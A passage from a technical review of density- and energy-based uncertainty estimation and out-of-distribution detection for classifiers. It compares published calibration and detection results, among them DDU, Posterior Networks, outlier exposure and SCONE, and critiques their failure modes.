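| SNGP, entropy | 1.80% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU, feature density | 0.85% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
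| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.76% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU detects unfamiliar images about as well as the ensemble does, but it has the same ECE as the ordinary classifier. This is expected, since its density estimate does not affect the class probabilities. When Bui and Liu tested DDU without temperature scaling on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it and the ordinary classifier both had an ECE of 0.153. SNGP, which does change the probabilities, had an ECE of 0.078.

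A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, reports that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in both calibration and detection while using close to the computation of a single network. Bui and Liu's figures fit the calibration claim, but those of Mukhoti and colleagues fit the detection claim less well, since SNGP clearly trailed the ensemble on house numbers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it also did worse on Tiny-ImageNet than the entropy of an ordinary classifier, 0.789 against 0.815. In Bui and Liu's tests, its predictions took 1.8 times as long as an ordinary classifier's. Both sets of figures come from researchers proposing a rival method, so they may understate what SNGP can do with careful tuning.

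To show how density and entropy scores differ, Mukhoti and colleagues added ambiguous digits to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data. Entropy was high on the ambiguous digits but took arbitrary values on the clothing. Feature density separated the clothing from the digits in a normalised residual network. In two older architectures without residual connections or normalisation, their densities overlapped, as expected from feature collapse. Because the architecture changed along with the normalisation, this comparison can't show how much the normalisation contributed.

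### Posterior Networks

Posterior Networks (2020) treat density as evidence. Like the Energy-Prior Network, they output a Dirichlet distribution, but they fit a separate normalising flow to the features of each class. Hart, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Improvements on Uncertainty Quantification for Node Classification via Distance-Based Regularization*, give the parameters as

$$\alpha_k=1+N_k\,p(z\mid k)$$

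where $N_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$. The product acts as a count of how many examples of that class support the prediction. Where every density vanishes, each $\alpha_k$ is 1 and the prediction is uniform.

Suppose each of three classes has 1,000 training examples, and an input has density 0.005 under one class and almost none under the others. The count for that class is 5, the parameters are (6, 1, 1) and the confidence is 0.75. If the extractor then shrinks all its features by a factor of 10, every density in a two-dimensional feature space rises a hundredfold. The count becomes 500 and the confidence becomes 0.996, although the data and their relative positions are the same.

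This shrinking lowers the training loss. Hart and colleagues prove that if the classes don't overlap and the network is flexible enough, it can bring the main part of the loss arbitrarily close to zero by squeezing each class into a tiny ball. Information that doesn't help separate the known classes can be lost in the process. In their example, a network sorts papers on support vector machines from papers on neural networks. The phrases "actor critic" and "policy network" would identify an unfamiliar paper on reinforcement learning, but they don't help with the sorting task, so the loss doesn't penalize the network for dropping them from its features.

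An added term favours spread-out Dirichlet distributions and limits the squeezing. But it also turns the loss into the one that Shen and colleagues analysed, whose ideal total strength is $K+1/\lambda$ regardless of the number of examples. A flexible network could reach that strength by stretching or squeezing its features until the density offsets $N_k$, so the "counts" need not grow with the dataset.

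For almost any input, a Posterior Network's confidence is guaranteed to vanish as the input is scaled up without limit. Hart and colleagues object that this guarantee provides little information about realistic inputs, because it holds even if familiar and unfamiliar classes overlap in feature space. In Bui and Liu's tests on CIFAR-10, a successor, the Natural Posterior Network, was less accurate than an ordinary classifier (92.8% against 96.0%) but had a somewhat lower expected calibration error on corrupted images, at 0.121. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) also combines evidential training with feature density, and adds spectral normalisation so that even a simple Gaussian estimate of the density is meaningful.

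### Using density only after training

Density can also correct a finished classifier. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, extended temperature scaling by giving each input its own temperature:

$$S(x)=w_0+\sum_l w_l\,s_l(x)$$

Here $s_l(x)$ is the distance from the input's features in layer $l$ to their $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training features. A larger distance suggests a lower density. The method, density-aware calibration, divides the logits by the temperature $S(x)$. A temperature of 10 has the same effect on the logits (4, 0, 0) as a scaled density of 0.1 in Density-Softmax. The weights $w_l$ cannot be negative, so a larger distance never increases the classifier's confidence. The weights can be fitted using only held-out familiar images.

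Tomani and colleagues tested twelve networks on images ranging from unaltered to heavily corrupted. These are some of the average ECEs:

| Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | With density added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 19.3% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.4% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 23.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 13.3% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
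| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Adding density improved calibration in 59 of the 60 combinations of network and correction method, but a constant temperature alone often gave most of the total improvement. For ViT-B, a transformer pretrained on a large image collection, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse, and adding density only reversed that. A more elaborate correction with density reduced its ECE to 3.3%.

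The gains on new classes were small. When a DenseNet169 trained on ImageNet was used to separate its training classes from 200 others, density raised the AUROC only from 0.849 to 0.855. The fitted weights were larger for hidden layers than for the logits, which suggests that earlier layers hold information about unfamiliarity that is missing from the output.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, applied the idea to detectors that locate cars, pedestrians and other road users in three dimensions. These detectors represent each possible object as a vector of 256 numbers, called a query. The researchers fitted a normalising flow for each class to the queries that had matched real objects in training, then used the log density of a new query to adjust several standard confidence corrections. For temperature scaling, they multiplied the constant temperature $T$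 by $1+\gamma\tanh(s\,d)$, where $d$ is the standardised log density, $s$ is a fitted sensitivity and $\gamma$ caps the adjustment. The cap limits the effect of a bad density estimate, but it also means that the prediction may not approach complete uncertainty, however unusual the object is.

The table gives calibration errors for a camera-based detector whose confidence is corrected with isotonic regression. For each class, the correction fits a separate rising step function from raw to corrected confidence.

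| Test data | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | With density added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Corrupted sensor data | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Using density barely reduced the error in familiar conditions and reduced it only a little on corrupted data, but it removed over a quarter of the remaining error on data from a different city. Density could help much more when all classes shared one fit. For example, it cut a LiDAR detector's error on corrupted data from 15.7% to 10.0%. Fitting each class separately did better even without density, with an error of 7.1%. None of these tests included kinds of object that the detector had not been trained to recognize.

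### Does the training term add anything?

If a correction after training can use density, constraining the features during training has to earn its extra cost. Bui and Liu varied the weight $\lambda$ of their penalty, which partly separates the two effects:

| Version | ECE, corrupted images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Accuracy, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.153 | 76.1% | 96.0% |
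| Density, no penalty | 0.086 | 77.0% | 96.1% |
| Density, $\lambda=0.0001$ | 0.060 | 79.2% | 96.0% |
| Density, $\lambda=1$ | 0.039 | 80.0% | 95.0% |

(An appendix gives the ordinary classifier's error as 0.053. This is probably a slip, because DDU's unaltered softmax also scored 0.153.)

Multiplying by the density accounts for most of the improvement, and it needs no special training of the extractor. The small penalty lowers the ECE by another 0.026. It also raises accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, which alone would narrow an overconfident classifier's gap between confidence and accuracy by about 0.022. So the penalty may help mainly by making the network more robust to corruption, with little effect on how well density tracks unfamiliarity.

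Bui and Liu did not include the decisive comparison, which would test Density-Softmax against an ordinary classifier with density-aware calibration on the same images. Until someone runs it, the case for the training penalty rests more on accuracy under covariate shift than on calibration.

### Training on pseudo-inputs in sparse regions

Training can also use density to decide where to place artificial examples. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022) estimates the density of the inputs themselves, then moves training points step by step towards lower density. A penalty pulls the model's uncertainty towards a chosen prior at the resulting pseudo-inputs. VOS instead generates its outliers in feature space.

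Segonne and colleagues tested models that predict a number and its variance, and models that generate images, but not classifiers. They trained the mean prediction first and the uncertainty afterwards, so the penalty can't make the mean less accurate. In a simple regression, pseudo-inputs near the data were enough to keep the variance high farther away.

Their benchmark had 24 regression datasets, half of them with a gap cut into the training data. The method had the best log-likelihood, their measure of calibration, on only two datasets, while the same model without pseudo-inputs was best on five. Segonne and colleagues accept this in exchange for safer uncertainty estimates. That may be reasonable, but higher uncertainty in sparse regions did not mean better calibration on the test data, even with gaps in training. They also warn that the method depends on the density estimate and can't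 be used as a black box. This is a serious restriction for photographs, where pixel density is a poor guide to familiarity.

### Distance and energy on graphs

On graphs, the links between nodes provide another way to shape the features. Hart and colleagues worked with a graph version of Posterior Networks, in which nodes share their evidence counts with their neighbours. They added a penalty on the distance between linked nodes in feature space:

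$$R=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the set of links. If unfamiliar nodes mostly link to each other, this keeps them together and makes it harder for the network to scatter them among the known classes. But the penalty is zero when all nodes have identical features, so it can also encourage collapse, and an unfamiliar node with familiar neighbours will be drawn towards them.

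On CiteSeer, a network of linked scientific papers, the AUROC for nodes from left-out classes rose from 0.707 to 0.790, but most of the gain came from retuning the original method and changing its activation function, which raised it to 0.780 without the penalty. On PubMed, another citation network, retuning raised the AUROC from 0.739 to 0.783, and the penalty raised it further to 0.818. The nodes from left-out classes were in the graph during training, without labels, which makes them easier to detect than nodes that were absent from training.

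Results were weaker for detecting the model's own mistakes. On CiteSeer, the AUROC for separating wrong from right predictions fell from 0.759 to 0.692. The area under the precision–recall curve rose in the same test, and on PubMed it rose from 0.41 to 0.95. Hart and colleagues interpret this as strong performance at the top of the ranking. A more likely explanation is that the new figures count correct predictions as the positives, which would make high values easy to reach.

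Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, return to energy and apply it after training. Their method, GEBM, extends GNNSafe's averaging by combining three energies: the node's own, one computed from the average of the neighbours' logits, and the average of the neighbours' energies. If two neighbours have logits (6, 0) and (0, 6), each has an energy of −6.00, and so the average of their energies is also −6.00. Averaging the logits first gives (3, 3), whose energy of −3.69 is higher because the neighbours disagree. GEBM separated familiar from unfamiliar nodes best on six of seven types of anomaly, and had the best average rank on every dataset.

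Fuchsgruber and colleagues also prove that the energy of any linear last layer fails to define a density over the features, as in the earlier example with logits $3x$ and $-3x$. They repair this with a Gaussian fitted to each class:

$$\hat E(z,y)=E(z,y)-\gamma\log\mathcal N(z\mid\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

The Gaussian term grows with the square of the distance and eventually outweighs the logits, so the energy is high far from the class centres, but it need not be lowest at the training data. With a single feature, logits $3z$ and $-3z$, and classes centred at 1 and −1 with variance 1, the energy at $\gamma=1$ is −2.1 at the class centre $z=1$, −6.6 at $z=4$ and 11.4 at $z=10$. The energy is lowest at $z=4$, so the point scored as most familiar is three standard deviations from the class centre. Raising $\gamma$ to 10 moves that minimum to $z=1.3$.

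## Experiments designed to find where the methods fail

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing methods they proposed themselves. A few studies were designed to find failures instead. They show that density training can capture the wrong properties of images and that penalties on outliers can interfere with classification. They also show that a network trained to be uncertain about new classes can lose accuracy on known classes that look different.

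### What density training learns

Elflein and colleagues tested whether energy-based models detect unfamiliar inputs better than other density models. They trained the energy-based models in three ways: contrastive divergence with Langevin samples, as in JEM; VERA, which uses a learned generator; and sliced score matching, which fits the slope of the log density without sampling from the model. Training with Langevin samples always diverged at 20 steps per update, so they used 100. They compared these models with a normalising flow and the energy of an ordinary classifier.

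The familiar data were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and two tables of measurements. The unfamiliar data included "natural" inputs, such as other image collections and held-out classes, and "non-natural" ones, such as noise, constant images and images with unscaled pixel values. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, where 50 is chance and 30.7 is the worst possible. Without labels, the energy-based models had these average relative gains:

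| Training | Gain over the classifier's energy | Gain over the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | 62.9% | 11.9% |
| VERA | 55.0% | 4.3% |
| Sliced score matching | 36.4% | −4.3% |

The gains over the classifier are less impressive than they look. The classifier scored only about 33 on the held-out classes in both tables, so a good density model could triple its score there. The classifier beat contrastive divergence on five of the eight natural image sets and score matching on six. It also separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than all three methods, scoring 62.8 against their 50.5 to 56.0. Elflein and colleagues chose their models using validation images from four of the eight sets, which probably favoured the energy-based models.

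One experiment tested the hypothesis that models trained without labels rely on local pixel patterns. It used noise images of varying smoothness, made by averaging random pixels over larger and larger blocks. A model trained on clothing images without labels assigned higher density to smoother noise, but a model trained with labels did not.

Adding a cross-entropy term improved detection of natural inputs by 29.6% on average and worsened detection of non-natural ones by 11.7%. The benefit on natural inputs varied with the training method. On CIFAR-10, adding the term improved detection by 7.3% for score matching but worsened it by 10.8% for contrastive divergence and 1.2% for VERA. A likely cause of the harm on non-natural inputs is that, as described earlier, density grew with distance from the training data, and this growth was exponential when the classification term had more weight. The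 weight therefore needs tuning, and tuning it for detection requires examples of unfamiliar inputs.

Elflein and colleagues also trained the energy-based models on a classifier's features instead of on pixels. Detection improved by an average of 53.7% on natural inputs and 11.0% on non-natural ones. The second average includes a complete failure on unscaled images when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. Scores for these images fell from 58.4 to 30.7 under contrastive divergence and from 63.5 to 30.7 under VERA, which means the models ranked essentially all of them as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

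Another remedy was to add bottlenecks, layers that compress the features to a fifth of their size after each block. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the reported gain for contrastive divergence on natural inputs was 20%, but the paper's breakdown doesn't support that figure. The average relative change over the five sets works out at about −2%. The score for house numbers rose from 60.7 to 78.0, but the score for textures fell from 76.2 to 63.5 and the score for scenes fell from 54.4 to 43.8.

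Newer energy-based models may do better. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) combines one with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and reports AUROCs between 0.968 and 0.984, but these are the best scores reached during training. In Knopov's JEM runs, detection performance rose and fell between checkpoints while accuracy barely changed, so picking the best checkpoint can make a method look considerably better than it is.

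*Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.479 for IGEBM, an older energy-based model, over twelve pairs of datasets. That average is partly an artefact, because the baselines were all trained on CIFAR-10, even for pairs in which house numbers or faces counted as familiar. If a fixed score separates two datasets with an AUROC of 0.58, swapping their roles gives 0.42, and the two average to 0.5, which is chance. On the four pairs in which CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, IGEBM averaged 0.518, still close to chance.

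Their own method doesn't use density. It measures how strongly and how erratically a diffusion model's noise predictions respond to an image. It scored 0.951 at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, but only 0.547 at telling them from CIFAR-100 images. Moving away from density therefore solved the easier problem but made little difference on the harder one.

### How outlier penalties interfere with classification

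Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that training on outliers can make a classifier worse at its original task. Their outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Ordinary training reached 95.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the alternatives reached these figures:

| Training | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 95.23% | 94.88% |
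| Energy loss | 95.88% | 94.13% |
| ICE, their own method | 96.02% | 96.38% |

Wu and colleagues propose three causes. One, "contradictory gradients", arises because cross-entropy raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others, whereas the energy loss on a familiar image raises every logit in proportion to that class's probability. Their analysis omits the loss's thresholds, but the published thresholds can make the conflict severe. For a familiar image with an energy of −11.19, a threshold $m_{\mathrm{in}}$ of −23 and a weight of 0.1, the energy term raises a wrong class's logit by 2 × 0.1 × 11.81 = 2.36 units for each unit by which cross-entropy lowers it.

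That does no harm as long as the correct logit rises faster, which it does if the network already classifies the image correctly. But if the network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.9 and the right class 0.05, a gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises the wrong class's logit by 1.23 and the right class's by 1.07, which reinforces the mistake.

Outlier exposure puts no such pressure on familiar images. Wu and colleagues object that it raises an outlier's logits for every class with a probability below $1/K$, which makes the outlier look more like those classes. This criticism seems weaker, since anyone who wants uncertain predictions on outliers wants this effect.

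"False likelihood" is a problem with using logits to measure familiarity. As in the earlier examples of linear logits, a feature can get a very high logit for a class even when it lies so far beyond the class's boundary that it would almost never occur in that class.

The remaining cause is that outlier exposure moves the features of outliers towards the region between the classes, and on the way they can mix with the features of familiar inputs. The paper calls this "distribution shift", though it is unrelated to shifts in the test data. The evidence is a two-dimensional simulation and some plots of trained features, in which outliers gather in the middle and the familiar clusters become long and thin. Such feature plots distort distances, so they are suggestive at best.

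ICE replaces the linear layer with a score based on the distance to a learned centre $m_k$ for each class:

$$h_k(z)=-(z-m_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-m_k)$$

The method pulls familiar features towards the centre of their own class and pushes outliers away from the nearest centre. The ablation best supports the gradient-based explanation. Replacing the energy loss with binary cross-entropy, which removes the contradiction, raised accuracy from 94.13% to 95.81%. Keeping the energy loss and changing only the last layer, which addresses false likelihood, lowered accuracy slightly, from 94.13% to 93.95%.

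ICE still doesn't make predictions uncertain far from the data. All classes share the matrix $\Sigma$, so the quadratic terms cancel in the softmax, and a linear layer could produce the same probabilities. Far from the data, the energy computed from $h_k$ rises without limit, while the confidence can still approach 1.

The strongest evidence against Wu and colleagues' criticism is in their own table. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop when they fine-tuned an existing classifier, which is how Liu and colleagues used the energy margin loss. Training from scratch lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and Hendrycks and colleagues had found that training from scratch with outliers improved it. Better thresholds might also reduce the conflict. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, derives both thresholds from the trained classifier's energies on validation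 data, although this again requires some outliers.

### Information that the classifier does not have

No choice of loss weight or threshold helps if the network maps a new class to the same features as a known one. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and a detector based on the distance to each class's features scored an AUROC of 0.537.

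To measure this overlap in larger networks, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the features of both, an advantage no real detector has. They applied it to networks trained on ImageNet, using three sources of unfamiliar images: textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes chosen to avoid overlap with the known ones. They treat the oracle's error as irreducible for any method that uses those features. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 5% for the largest network, which had been pretrained on data from across the internet.

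The term "irreducible" is too strong. For example, if familiar features lie between −1 and 1 and unfamiliar ones lie on both sides of that range, no linear classifier can separate them well, but distance from zero separates them perfectly. The oracle also uses features learned without outliers, and training on outliers can change those features. The overlap between cats and dogs is more convincing evidence because it has a clear cause: nothing in the task rewarded the network for telling them apart.

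Useful features don't guarantee good detection. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given unfamiliar set, the distance-based detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD did worse on textures and on plants and animals, so one can't choose the right directions without data from the unfamiliar set.

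Detectors that use class probabilities also confuse label uncertainty with unfamiliarity. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so networks are rightly uncertain about their labels. Separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD by uncertainty gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were so confident about images of striped textures that detection was close to chance.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, take up this argument in an experiment with an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. The test set was 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. House numbers were more common among the most uncertain predictions, but so many CIFAR-10 images had equally high entropy that an entropy threshold could not reject one group without rejecting much of the other. Disagreement between the networks was not systematically higher on house numbers. They propose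 modeling the joint distribution $p(x,y)$. JEM already does this, but its density separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers poorly.

#### Remedies that Li and colleagues tested

Adding a distance-based score to softmax confidence helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets. An approximate Bayesian treatment of the last layer got worse at detection as the amount of familiar training data grew, approaching the performance of an ordinary network. This fits the argument that model uncertainty should vanish with enough data.

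Another remedy is to add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This is a harsh test, because the network saw only two kinds of outlier during training. More varied outliers improved the outlier exposure method and should help an extra class too, though they cannot cover every future input.

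Some density models failed in a different way, becoming worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as they fitted the familiar data better. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class's features in an ImageNet network, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. The fit steadily worsened, while detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. For normalising flows trained on faces, detection of CIFAR-10 images improved with the fit at first, then declined as the fit improved further. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly on textures.

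Their example of two normal distributions, with familiar data centred at 0 and unfamiliar data at 2, shows how a density model that fits better can be worse at detection. The correct density model has an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred at a very large negative value fits terribly, but its AUROC is 0.921 because it ranks lower values as more familiar than higher ones, which is the best possible ranking here. A model centred at a very large positive value would reverse that ranking and perform very badly, so the example doesn't offer a way to build a detector.

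Pretraining is the strongest practical reply to Li and colleagues. With softmax confidence as the score, FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 83.2% for a small network to 56.2% for the largest pretrained one. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, did much better still, with little change in accuracy. Seeing the "new" classes during pretraining clearly helps. That improvement may be all that matters to someone deploying a classifier, but the earlier exposure makes the test less informative about inputs that are new to the whole system.

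### Detecting new classes and recognising altered ones

Li and colleagues' most worrying result is that outlier exposure made a network less accurate on known classes. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using the TIN-597 dataset as outliers. They then measured accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on two other datasets with the same classes. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these tests, averaged over three training runs, and also lowered it on ordinary test images.

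Part of the drop may come from the choice of data. TIN-597 and the two other collections all contain many ImageNet photographs, so the network may have learned to be uncertain about anything with that look. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says that models trained on outliers generally tend to overfit the differences in appearance between datasets. The SCOOD benchmark counters this by mixing images of known classes into the unlabelled outliers, so that appearance alone cannot identify the new classes. The shared ImageNet look does not explain the drop on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

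#### Does the energy margin loss have the same problem?

Li and colleagues tested the uniform-label penalty of outlier exposure but not an energy margin. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *The Best of Both Worlds*. The table includes their proposed remedy, DUL. "Noisy" means test images with added Gaussian noise, and the rows for ordinary training use energy as the detection score.

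| Familiar data | Training | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 87.4% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy margin loss | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary | 85.2% | 74.8% | 51.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | Outlier exposure | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
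| ImageNet-200 | Energy margin loss | 84.1% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | DUL | 85.7% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the energy margin loss has the same problem in a milder form. The problem does not show up at all in accuracy on the original images, which may be why earlier papers missed it. On ImageNet-200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, the energy margin loss lowered accuracy on noisy images by only 1.5 percentage points, but it also made detection worse than it was without outlier training.

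The weight of the energy penalty matters a great deal. In a separate sweep on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0 to 0.001 lowered FPR95 from 20.6% to 13.5%, while the error on noisy images rose only from 9.6% to 10.3%. At 0.1, the weight Liu and colleagues used, FPR95 was 6.1% and the error on noisy images was 24.4%. Someone who expects noisy inputs could therefore use the smaller weight and keep about half of the reduction in FPR95 with very little added error.

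Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem about outlier exposure:

$$\mathrm{Error}_{\mathrm{cov}}\;\ge\;C-\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{sem}}\bigl[R-\log K\bigr]^{1/2}-2d$$

$R$, which is at least $\log K$, is the outlier exposure penalty on new classes, and $C$ is a constant. The distance $d$ measures how differently the available networks can behave on new classes and on altered images of known classes. As $R$ approaches its minimum of $\log K$, the middle term vanishes and the lower bound on the error rises.

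The theorem explains less than it seems to. It measures error as cross-entropy, which can rise because predictions become less confident, even if every predicted label stays correct. A very flexible network can also treat two distinguishable sets of images completely differently, which makes $d$ close to its maximum of 1 and may make the bound uninformative. For the energy loss, Zhang and colleagues rely on the fact that gradient descent lowers the largest logit most. The measured drop in accuracy is much better evidence than either argument.

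#### Objectives that try to do both

DUL, short for decoupled uncertainty learning, outputs a Dirichlet distribution and fine-tunes it with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{in}}}\bigl[-\log p(y\mid x)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\lambda\,\lVert\max(0,\,h_0+m-h)\rVert+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_0)\bigr]$$

where $h$ measures the spread of the Dirichlet on an outlier, $p$ is the resulting list of class probabilities, and $h_0$ and $p_0$ are their values before fine-tuning. The first penalty asks for a spread at least $m$ wider than before. The second keeps the class probabilities where they were.

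DUL avoids this conflict by not training the network to make uncertain predictions. If the original network calls an aeroplane a dog with 99% confidence, DUL trains it to keep doing so and to signal the unfamiliarity separately. This helps a system that uses the separate signal, but not one that uses only the class probabilities. Adding DUL's second penalty to the energy margin loss brought accuracy on noisy images back up from 79.0% to 87.5% and kept FPR95 low, at 6.2%. Adding it to outlier exposure also brought accuracy back up, but raised FPR95 from 6.6% to 29.6%, because outlier exposure trains the network towards uniform predictions, which DUL's penalty discourages.

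*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when the outliers come from unlabelled data gathered during deployment, which will include known classes. The pool was 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% noisy CIFAR-10 images and 10% house numbers, so 90% of the "outliers" showed known classes. (One caption swaps the last two shares, but the same results appear elsewhere with the shares given here.)

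| Training | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95, house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, energy score | 75.1% | 35.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 37.6% | 0.8% |
| Energy margin loss | 20.7% | 0.9% |
| WOODS | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| SCONE, their own method | 84.7% | 10.9% |

The energy margin loss detected house numbers almost perfectly, but its accuracy on noisy images was only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. WOODS, an earlier method for mixed pools, also tries to give the pool positive energy, but it limits how many familiar training images may have positive energy and how large the classification loss may be. SCONE tightens the first limit by requiring familiar images to have energy below a negative margin $\eta$. Lower energy means larger logits, so it takes more noise to change the predicted class.

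Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Suppose each altered image lies within a distance $\delta$ of a familiar one in feature space, and the difference between the two logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If every familiar image is correctly classified with energy below $-\log2-\tfrac12L\delta$, then every altered image is also correctly classified. They also conclude that the detector accepts the altered images, but this result is trivial. They set the two logits to $f/2$ and $-f/2$, so the energy never exceeds $-\log2$, and a detector that rejects only positive energies would accept every input, including the house numbers.

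In practice, higher accuracy on noisy images still comes with a higher FPR95. Moving the margin from 0 to −10 raised accuracy on noisy images from 52.8% to 84.7% and FPR95 from 2.1% to 10.9%. On 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE was more accurate than WOODS on noisy images (65.3% against 44.5%) but had a higher FPR95 (27.1% against 10.5%). SCONE also benefits from having the same kind of noise in its pool. When Zhang and colleagues trained it with outliers that included no noisy images of known classes, its accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images was 78.8%, no better than with the energy margin loss.

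Zhang and colleagues' results show that the damage can occur without contamination, but contamination can make it far worse. When the pool contained no noisy images, WOODS reached 76.4% accuracy on such images, slightly above ordinary training. Its limit on the classification loss and its narrow set of outliers may both have protected its accuracy.

Later methods extend the idea to other settings. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) adds a term that keeps confidence stable as the data change over time. *ΔEnergy* (2025) fine-tunes models that match images with text, using the change in energy during matching. It reports better accuracy under covariate shift and AUROC gains of 10% to 25% over recent methods. These results are evidence against the claim that detection and generalisation must always conflict, but they do not show that a network can make its class probabilities uncertain on new classes without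 doing worse on altered inputs from known classes.

Another possible defence is that the methods are meant to detect new classes, and that some altered images should be rejected anyway. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shifts range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a system should discard its predictions in the impossible cases. This justifies raising uncertainty on badly damaged images, but not losing accuracy on images that an ordinary network can still classify, which included most of the noisy CIFAR-10 images.

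### The failures and their remedies

| Cause of failure | Evidence | Methods affected | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density follows smoothness and other low-level patterns | Elflein and colleagues: smoother noise had higher density | Energy-based models trained without labels | Labels, classifier features and bottlenecks, with uneven gains |
| Density grows with distance from the data | Elflein and colleagues: exponential growth under a heavy classification term | JEM and similar joint models | Tuning the classification weight |
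| Energy and classification losses push logits in opposite directions | Wu and colleagues: 94.1% accuracy from scratch, against 95.1% for ordinary training | Energy losses; outlier exposure to a lesser extent | Fine-tuning; ICE |
| New classes share features with known ones | Li and colleagues: an AUROC of 0.537 for dogs against aeroplanes, cats and trucks | Feature densities, energy and confidence | Pretraining on more varied data |
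| Ambiguous labels look like unfamiliar inputs | Li and colleagues: an AUROC of about 0.6 on photographs with several labels | Scores based on class probabilities | A joint density, proposed by Aldomà and colleagues |
| Test outliers differ from training outliers | Li and colleagues: an extra class caught bottles but missed hamsters | Extra classes and outlier exposure | More varied outliers |
| A better density fit can mean worse detection | Li and colleagues: detection improved as a Gaussian model of features got worse | Density models of pixels or features | Scores based on diffusion trajectories |
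| Uncertainty spreads from outliers to altered known classes | Zhang and colleagues: accuracy on noisy images fell from 87.4% to 79.0% with the energy margin loss | Outlier exposure and the energy margin loss | A smaller weight; DUL |
| The outlier pool contains known classes | Bai and colleagues: accuracy on noisy images fell from 75.1% to 20.7% with the energy margin loss | Outlier exposure, the energy margin loss and WOODS | SCONE, with weaker detection |

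## Independent comparisons on calibration and detection

Researchers who propose a method usually tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Independent evaluators have less reason to favour one method, and their results contradict some of the original papers. However, they have tested outlier exposure and scores computed from ordinary classifiers far more often than energy-based training terms.

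### Setting the temperature by energy

Energy can also adjust a classifier's confidence after training. In 2024, Kim and Kwon, in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, extended temperature scaling by giving each input a temperature that depends on its energy:

1. Find one temperature $T_0$ by ordinary temperature scaling on familiar validation images.
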